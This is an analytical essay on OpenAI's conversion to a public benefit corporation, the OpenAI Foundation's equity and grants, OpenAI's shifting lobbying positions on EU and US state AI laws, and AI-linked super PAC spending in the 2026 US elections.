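OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge it. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the revised plan on October 28.

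The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a *public benefit corporation*. Directors of such a company must weigh the public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on its gains. The foundation received 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's share at about $135 billion and reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032.

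The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that level. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. He announced an initial philanthropic commitment of $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical defences against the risks that AI brings.

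The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares let the foundation alone appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company must give the foundation the staff time and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much that is.

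### What the nonprofit would receive under each structure

Comparing the two structures requires the sum of all the old caps, which is the most that investors and employees could ever have collected. The caps were private, so the table below uses two assumed totals, $300 billion and $1 trillion. It is based on the assumptions that the owners will eventually receive money equal to the company's value, and that the nonprofit would have received nothing until everyone else had reached their caps. It leaves out the warrant and any later sales of shares.

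| Value of OpenAI | Old structure, caps totalling $300 billion | Old structure, caps totalling $1 trillion | New structure, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
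| $20 trillion | $19.7 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

With the lower total, the nonprofit does better under the new structure if OpenAI is worth less than about $405 billion. With the higher total, the threshold is about $1.35 trillion. Above the threshold, the nonprofit does better under the old structure, and at $20 trillion it would have received nearly four times as much. The warrant would narrow the gap, but closing it would require raising the foundation's stake to about 95% of the company, which no other shareholder would have accepted.

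Even a small chance that OpenAI becomes hugely valuable makes the nonprofit's old claim valuable. Suppose OpenAI had a 99% chance of ending up worth $300 billion and a 1% chance of $20 trillion, an average of roughly $500 billion, which was its valuation in October 2025. The old claim would be worth $190 billion or more on average, and the nonprofit's 26% stake about $129 billion. But the result depends heavily on the odds. If OpenAI were certain to stay at $500 billion and the caps totalled $1 trillion, the old claim would be worthless. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it says it is aiming for.

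### The case for the change

OpenAI's main argument is that it needs more capital than a capped company can raise. *Our structure* presents ordinary shares as a way to raise money and to attract and keep talented staff. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a journalist's critical analysis of a private letter OpenAI sent to Bonta's office in May 2025, argues that the need for money also dominated that letter. It concludes that OpenAI seemed to fear slower fundraising more than the influence of profit, which its founders had set out to avoid.

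OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft and others while its investors' profits were capped, but it now needs more money, and investors have recently been hesitant even without caps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that the company wanted to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. They would presumably have paid even less for shares with a limited return.

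The argument about capital is a good one, but it depends on a large increase in OpenAI's value. If the caps totalled $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion from a capped OpenAI worth $2.3 trillion. To get the same amount from a 26% stake, it would need OpenAI to be worth $5 trillion. On those numbers, dropping the caps would have to more than double the company's eventual value before the nonprofit came out ahead, and the increase would have to be even larger if the caps totalled less.

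The other argument for the change is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. It had only about $14 million at the start of 2025, and under the old structure it might have waited many years for a payout. Taylor wrote that it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is probably the strongest point in favour of the change, because money for preventing a dangerous outbreak or testing AI systems is much more useful before the danger appears than after.

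### The objections

In the first half of 2025, coalitions of California nonprofits and a group of former OpenAI employees pressed the attorneys general to intervene. The nonprofits were mainly concerned that charitable assets would pass into private hands for less than they were worth, while the former employees mainly wanted the nonprofit to keep control. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that the arguments in one petition against the plan failed when the facts were presented fairly.

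The former employees formally got the nonprofit control they had asked for, but CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the settlement full of holes. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", since nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, by dismissing Altman, but it took him back within days after employees and investors revolted, and most of the directors responsible left. This failed attempt supports Weissman's conclusion more strongly than no attempt would have, because it suggests that the legal power to remove a chief executive is hard to use against people who can take the staff and the money elsewhere.

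The two boards also overlap. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year. Directors who serve on both must decide, for example, whether the foundation should object to a share sale that the company wants, after hearing the company's reasons for it at length. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's website. He adds expertise, but the other directors can outvote him.

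### What the foundation has given

The foundation's tax filing for 2025, which the New York Times obtained, listed equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of those assets.

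The foundation's giving sped up in 2026. In March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a report by the Chinese business outlet TMTPost. By that record, the foundation is keeping its promise for the first year, and is ahead of schedule if approved grants count.

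Much of the funding that the foundation has publicly described is for medical research. This funding began in April with a programme on Alzheimer's disease. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can use freely. One project will test how well AI predicts the way small molecules spread through the body. Better predictions could reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials.

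Community groups have received smaller sums. The first People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second fund gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, so the grants don't look like disguised marketing.

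Little of this deals directly with how people will earn a living if AI takes over their work. In March, Taylor named jobs and economic impact as one of the foundation's areas and promised "substantial resources" for the most promising approaches. The foundation's website now lists life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society as its three priority programmes. Jobs no longer have a separate heading, though the foundation may be funding work on them under one of these three.

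The spending is still small beside the foundation's wealth. At $1 billion every eight months, the foundation would take nearly 17 years to meet its $25 billion pledge, and longer in practice because some current grants fall outside the two causes the pledge covers. US law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets a year, which on $167 billion would be over $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to do this because it isn't legally a private foundation. It also has a reasonable excuse for now, because nearly all its wealth is in shares it cannot easily sell.

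### The stock market listing and the size of the stake

A stock market listing would give the foundation a place to sell its shares. OpenAI took the first formal step in June 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft of the registration document that US regulators require. It had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By September the listing had slipped to 2027. Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). EconoTimes now reports a target of the first half of that year.

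Until then, new shares will keep diluting the foundation's stake, whether OpenAI issues them to raise money, to pay employees or to make the gift it has offered to the US government. Selling $20 billion of new shares at a total value of $1.25 trillion would cut a 26% stake to about 25.6%. OpenAI has raised money since October 2025, so the foundation probably already holds less than 26%. OpenAI will have to list its largest shareholders when it makes the registration document public.

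A smaller stake could still be worth more. If the company were worth $1.25 trillion, 20% of it would be worth $250 billion, well above what the foundation's stake was worth at the end of 2025. But California's agreement sets no minimum percentage, so the foundation could keep full control of the company while its claim on the profits gradually shrank.

### Which promises had legal force

The caps were binding contracts, but the parties to a contract can change it, and the nonprofit's board was on one side of these contracts and controlled the company on the other. Members of the public had no right to enforce them. The attorneys general could have gone to court on the public's behalf, but they chose to make sure that the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as its financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG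 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California accepted the deal on condition that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither state published a calculation of the price in those documents. OpenAI was therefore able to end its promise to give humanity everything above the caps by compensating the nonprofit.

The duty to put the mission first became narrower. Under the 2019 design, the company's primary legal duty was to its charter in everything it did. Now directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. This rule is unusually strict and valuable, but in other decisions directors may weigh the mission against profits. Decisions about prices, access for poorer countries and the division of the gains from AI mostly fall outside the rule, so the legal protection for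 sharing wealth is now weaker than the protection for safety.

The nonprofit's control is now easier for an outsider to enforce. OpenAI has signed an agreement with California that a San Francisco court can interpret and that OpenAI cannot end without the state's consent. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and the foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, though, and the foundation's board can still give up its Class N shares.

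The agreement did not settle Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and now owns a rival AI business, accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. In its May 2025 letter, the company told Bonta that Musk was already litigating some of the petition's legal arguments. Under one clause, the agreement does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, so California's approval of the restructuring was not a ruling on Musk's claims.

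The foundation's $25 billion pledge has the least legal force of all. It does not appear in California's agreement or in Delaware's list of conditions, and California's agreement rules out any "other understandings" between the parties on the same subject. Charity law prevents the foundation from handing its money to OpenAI's shareholders, and a state could sue if it did. But no contract requires the foundation to spend $25 billion or sets a deadline for doing so.

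## Lobbying over AI rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful AI models. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House to shield AI companies from state rules through a voluntary partnership, which it presented as a route to prosperity. OpenAI has since accepted safety laws in California and New York that are milder than the California bill it opposed in 2024.

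Most of these rules are about safety, but OpenAI now uses prosperity as one of its main arguments against them. Its requests on copyright and legal liability also affect who gets paid and who bears the losses.

### Exemptions in Brussels, licences in Washington

Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to a Fortune (2025) report on a later hearing. Licensing is one of the strictest forms of regulation short of a ban, because a company needs permission before it acts.

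Eight months earlier, in September 2022, OpenAI had argued for lighter regulation in a white paper for European Union officials. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators were debating whether general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, should count as high-risk because a customer might use them for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI wrote of its main language model at the time: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

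The white paper is more reasonable than that line suggests. One draft of the rules exempted companies that banned high-risk uses of their systems, but withdrew the exemption if a company had reason to think that someone might misuse its systems. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting companies that banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps to prevent it. It also wanted to release safety fixes without repeating the official checks, and to keep low-stakes tasks such as drafting a job advert out of the high-risk category. It argued that education and employment should be able to "benefit broadly from AI advancements".

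Altman's Senate proposal was aimed at models much more capable than GPT-3, so the two positions are technically compatible. However, the exemption OpenAI wanted would also have been open to GPT-4, which the company released in March 2023 while the Act was still under negotiation.

TIME made the white paper public in June 2023. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The International Business Times quoted an anonymous European Commission source who complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" at a meeting. That complaint doesn't fit the white paper, which offered replacement wording for several clauses.

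OpenAI got much of what it wanted. By April 2023 the European Parliament's negotiators had deleted the entry that would have made general-purpose systems high-risk by default, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). It is hard to say how much of this was due to OpenAI, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties. OpenAI still faced regulation under the final Act, which created separate duties for general-purpose models, including documentation and a copyright policy, with extra safety duties for the most powerful ones.

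### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety protocols, undergo outside audits and report incidents, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. This was lighter than licensing, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

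OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued for federal policy instead of a "patchwork of state laws" and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it covered any company doing business in the state. He said he too would prefer Congress to act, but it had not done so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

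A company can sincerely prefer federal law, but while Congress is passing nothing, stating that preference commits the company to little and can justify opposing any state bill. A blogger writing as jeanne-s, in a critical history of OpenAI's lobbying, calls the position unfalsifiable because "every concrete proposal is the wrong one". The criticism was fair in 2024, but OpenAI's later acceptance of two state laws weakens it.

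### The March 2025 submission

OpenAI gave its fullest account of how prosperity depends on policy in a 15-page submission to the White House, which was preparing a national AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). Lehane signed the submission on March 13 and marked it for public release.

In its economic argument, OpenAI claims that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. More use raises productivity, which pays for further innovation, in what OpenAI calls a "flywheel". It says this process is threatened by autocratic governments, above all China's, and by "layers of laws and bureaucracy". By this reasoning, almost any rule that slows an AI company down also makes the public poorer.

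The submission's strongest part is its argument about prices. A cheap or free tool helps people who own no shares, and competition can pass much of the gain to users. But lower prices do little for someone who has lost their income, and the submission includes no proposal for a dividend, a tax on AI profits or a new safety net. OpenAI published those ideas 13 months later.

| What OpenAI asked for | How it linked this to prosperity | Who could lose |
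|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | Companies innovate faster and stay ahead of China | People whom the state laws would protect |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Better models bring more innovation and knowledge | Writers, artists and publishers who want payment |
| Public support and faster permits for data centres and power | Hundreds of thousands of jobs and stronger local economies | Taxpayers if projects fail; neighbours if reviews are weaker |
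| Faster government purchasing of AI | Public services that keep people "safe, prosperous, and free" | Agencies, if quicker checks miss security flaws |

OpenAI proposed a federal partnership that companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Members would share information about their models and help to develop safety standards. In return they would get protection from liability, including *preemption*, under which federal law would override state rules on the security of the most advanced models. OpenAI gave the example of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. It acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

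This is close to the reverse of Altman's 2023 proposal. He had proposed licences, which companies must obtain before they can operate, whereas OpenAI now wanted a voluntary federal scheme that would reward those who joined. Altman's language also changed. In May 2025 he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune reported.

OpenAI explains its position by citing competition from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that OpenAI considered at best roughly equal to several American ones. OpenAI argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which would give the Chinese companies an advantage. This is a real concern for rules that are expensive to follow, but a much weaker argument against a rule that only requires a company to publish its safety plans.

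The copyright request bears most directly on who shares in AI's gains, because the dispute is largely about whether AI companies must pay for the copyrighted work they use. OpenAI wanted the government to defend *fair use*, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use all data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is overstated, because a company without fair use can still buy licences, and OpenAI has already signed paid deals with several news publishers.

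Royalties would be one way to share AI income with the people whose work made the models possible. OpenAI argues that it owes them nothing for training, which works against sharing the gains more widely, at least with this group. It can reasonably respond that mandatory payment might entrench the leading companies, which could afford licences that start-ups could not.

OpenAI also asked the government to watch copyright litigation and intervene where important principles were at stake. In September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This was the kind of intervention OpenAI had requested, though the department may have reached its view independently.

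OpenAI wanted the government to support AI infrastructure with tax credits, loans and commitments to buy computing power. It also proposed exemptions from federal environmental review and priority access to scarce equipment such as electrical transformers. It supported a sovereign wealth fund, but as a way to channel capital into AI infrastructure. In the April 2026 paper, a public fund would pay its returns to citizens. One fund can both invest in data centres and distribute the profits, but in 2025 OpenAI mentioned only the investing.

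In one proposal that did point towards sharing, OpenAI suggested that governments require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute" (computing power). It did not specify an amount, but the requirement would have been binding on companies like itself, which is more than it offered on safety.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a provision into that year's budget bill under which no state could have enforced its AI laws for a decade. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, Congress dropped the provision at the last minute, Bloomberg Government reported. *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026) reports that by April 2026 federal preemption of state AI laws had failed twice in Congress and OpenAI was still actively pushing for it.

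Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, alleges that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft want "blanket AI preemption". OpenAI's written request in March 2025 was narrower, since the specific protection it described covered rules on frontier model security. But OpenAI also complained in that submission about all 781 AI bills before state legislatures, so critics understandably expect it to ask for broader protection.

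On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy of light regulation. The order cannot repeal those laws, so they remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

California passed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047. It makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits. In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

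Lehane presented this as harmonisation. The European part of the offer had substance, because the EU code includes detailed safety commitments. The federal part was much weaker, because a company could have used it to replace duties set by California's legislature with an agreement it had helped to negotiate. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law includes a limited version of the idea, letting the state accept equivalent federal incident reporting. OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards a common national approach.

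#### The subpoena dispute

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, accused OpenAI of using subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to intimidate its critics. Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had issued it as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI was using the case as a pretext to suggest that Musk was behind its opponents.

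Kwon replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Kwon called subpoenas to outside parties a normal part of litigation.

Encode's court brief gives OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask about money from Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed documents about SB 53, which Calvin said the subpoena also covered. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". The exchange does not establish that OpenAI intended to frighten anyone, but a small nonprofit faces legal costs and a loss of privacy whatever the intention. Such demands can discourage other groups from opposing a company on legislation.

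#### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another safety law for the largest AI developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI supported the final version but repeated that it would prefer a national standard. The super PAC Leading the Future opposed the law's sponsor, Alex Bores.

OpenAI resisted the bill that included audits and broad powers to sue, then accepted two laws built mainly around disclosure. Those laws are legally binding, which the federal partnership OpenAI proposed would not have been. OpenAI has therefore not opposed every binding rule, contrary to jeanne-s's claim.

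There is still little federal law on AI. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. That month OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to develop AI more slowly, and it suspended training of its strongest models, as Lau and colleagues reported. The pause is a real sacrifice and is somewhat at odds with the company's earlier demand for rules that don't slow it down. But the pause is voluntary, so OpenAI can decide when to end it.

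### Does a patchwork hurt small firms and growth?

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is partly sound, because much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. A firm with ten employees may need the same legal advice as one with ten thousand, and different laws in different states multiply that cost. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 separate state *privacy* laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. That forecast is for the extreme case in which every state passes a law, but nearly any business with customer records would bear some of the cost.

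The argument that AI rules hurt start-ups applies poorly to the laws OpenAI has put the most effort into. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold for training costs, and SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both bills require almost nothing of a start-up building an app on top of ChatGPT. The start-up might suffer indirectly if OpenAI raised prices or delayed a release, but writing a safety report costs very little compared with training a leading model.

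The 781 bills in OpenAI's submission also make the patchwork look larger than it is, because they were proposals and most state bills never pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, many of them on narrow subjects such as faked images or the government's own use of AI. A company still has the burden of checking which of these apply to it.

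Evidence on growth is weaker for either side. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $500 billion in October 2025, just after Newsom signed SB 53, to $852 billion the following April. That rise makes it hard to believe OpenAI's 2024 warning that rules of this kind threaten the industry's growth. It doesn't prove that the law was harmless, because worldwide demand for AI could hide a modest harm.

Wanting one set of rules is also different from wanting lighter rules. Congress could end the patchwork of state laws with a single strict law, and a company troubled mainly by inconsistency should be fairly happy with that. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for preemption combined with a voluntary scheme, which would have ended the inconsistency by removing obligations. In 2026 it supported SB 3444, a state bill that, according to jeanne-s, was designed to protect AI companies from liability when their systems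 cause critical harm. OpenAI seems less troubled by state legislation when it reduces the company's obligations. When injured people cannot recover their losses from a company, they bear more of the cost of AI themselves.

In Europe, the AI Act already gives companies one law for 27 countries, which may well be cheaper to obey than separate national laws, but they have continued to lobby for weaker rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Their complaint about timing was fair, because the technical guidance was late. In April 2026 Rojas reported that Mistral had presented a 22-point plan in Brussels for speeding up AI development. The technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a study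 Rojas cites by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

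The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. The table combines their spending, taken from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), with Tanglis and O'Grady's count of AI lobbyists. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025 |
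|---|---|---|
| Meta | $6.0 million | 55 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | 45 |
| Microsoft | $3.0 million | 63 |
| Anthropic | $2.0 million | 28 or fewer |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | 28 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | 28 or fewer |

The spending column covers every subject a company lobbied on. Meta's figure of about $6 million includes lobbying on children's online safety, privacy and trade, not just AI. Its total has also barely changed. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) reported $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported $5.9 million a year later.

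The growth in lobbying spending has come from companies that specialize in AI. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million and Anthropic's from $360,000 to $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI spent about $2.2 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than twice the cash it awarded for research on its prosperity proposals.

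Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that the two AI companies told Congress they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. These are mostly commercial concerns. Stan's short summary of the filings doesn't mention a wealth fund or taxes on capital, but it could easily have left out a smaller topic.

POGO's totals are not comparable with those in the table. Its growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their amounts in the table add up to about $4.4 million. POGO may have counted some money twice by adding the fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which a company's own total normally includes already. Both sets of figures show a clear upward trend.

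Combined spending totals also hide disagreements between the companies. POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, the biggest spender among the AI specialists, has promoted tighter rules, so some of the $7.5 million went to lobbying that OpenAI may have opposed.

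Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and corporate trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings between a lobbyist and a client, and unions, universities and advocacy organisations made up the rest. Many of the corporate clients were hospitals, banks and retailers, which buy AI and may want very different rules from the companies selling it. Even so, a member of Congress deciding how to divide the gains from AI will hear from far more lobbyists for employers and investors than for workers.

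All these figures leave out state and local lobbying, as Fortune (2026) points out. This omission is serious because OpenAI fought over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act in Sacramento and Albany. The figures also exclude election spending. Major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PAC operations for the 2026 midterms by April, according to an estimate Fortune quotes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would need more than six years to spend that much on federal lobbying at their latest rate.

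## Money in the 2026 US elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its largest donors are two venture capitalists and the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic and several of its staff back it. Leading the Future spent heavily against the author of an AI safety law, who lost, but its most expensive campaign in the general election failed. The policies the two networks promoted had little to do with sharing the wealth from AI.

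### Who paid

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and promised to oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, accused their opponents of trying to stop American workers from benefiting from AI. Vlasto also works for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and the two leaders hoped to repeat its success.

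Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Another committee, Building the Future, joined late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a dark money affiliate, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns.

The table separates the main gifts by whose money it was.

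| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Meta | Company | Its own committees | At least $65 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million, not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Public First, a super PAC | $1 million |
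| Five other Anthropic employees | Staff | Public First, a super PAC | $2.2 million |

The Leading the Future network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of election filings. In April 2026, however, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may come from pledges or from undisclosed gifts to Build American AI.

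Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, gives a total of $125 million and cites federal filings, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the group's cash. Koltai also reports that the lead committee had paid out about $52 million. The committee raised $75.1 million, which would leave about $23 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a close figure, with the group having just over $20 million left after the election.

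None of the large gifts on record came from OpenAI itself. The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future, which news reports often call "OpenAI-backed", and Andreessen and Horowitz together gave twice as much as the Brockmans. OpenAI could have given to Build American AI without the public knowing, so the filings cannot show that the company gave nothing.

Meta's election money more clearly comes from the company itself. By June 2026 it had four committees, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker. One worked on state races in Texas and another on state races in Illinois. The other two held $45 million and $20 million but were dormant. Together, the four had spent only $1.9 million, but the reserves may still make state legislators cautious about opposing Meta.

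### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 and another in July. Press reports conflicted about the first. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) called the recipient a super PAC. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) correctly named the recipient as Public First Action but reported that the money would back political candidates.

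Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) said in July that both its donations were solely for the group's public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic (2026) did not mention the restriction when it announced the first donation in February, and it complained that "vast resources" were flowing to political organisations on the other side. Public First Action also takes part in elections through three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First, which works with both parties.

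The group could have paid for its election work without using Anthropic's gifts. It gave the three super PACs about $24 million, by Koltai's figures. By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic and the rest from other donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But outsiders cannot confirm how the group used each gift. A restricted donation can also help a campaign indirectly by paying for staff and research that the group would otherwise have to fund with unrestricted money.

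Anthropic's leaders and staff also gave money without that restriction. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $1 million from Amodei in May and about $2.15 million from five other Anthropic employees in June. It also lists $250,000 from a Google DeepMind engineer and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee. In the same quarter, Public First passed $3.3 million to other political committees. Most of its money went to Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily on one race in New York, so the Anthropic employees probably helped pay for that campaign. Their gifts were as personal as the Brockmans', so they should count no more against Anthropic's promises than the Brockmans' do against OpenAI's.

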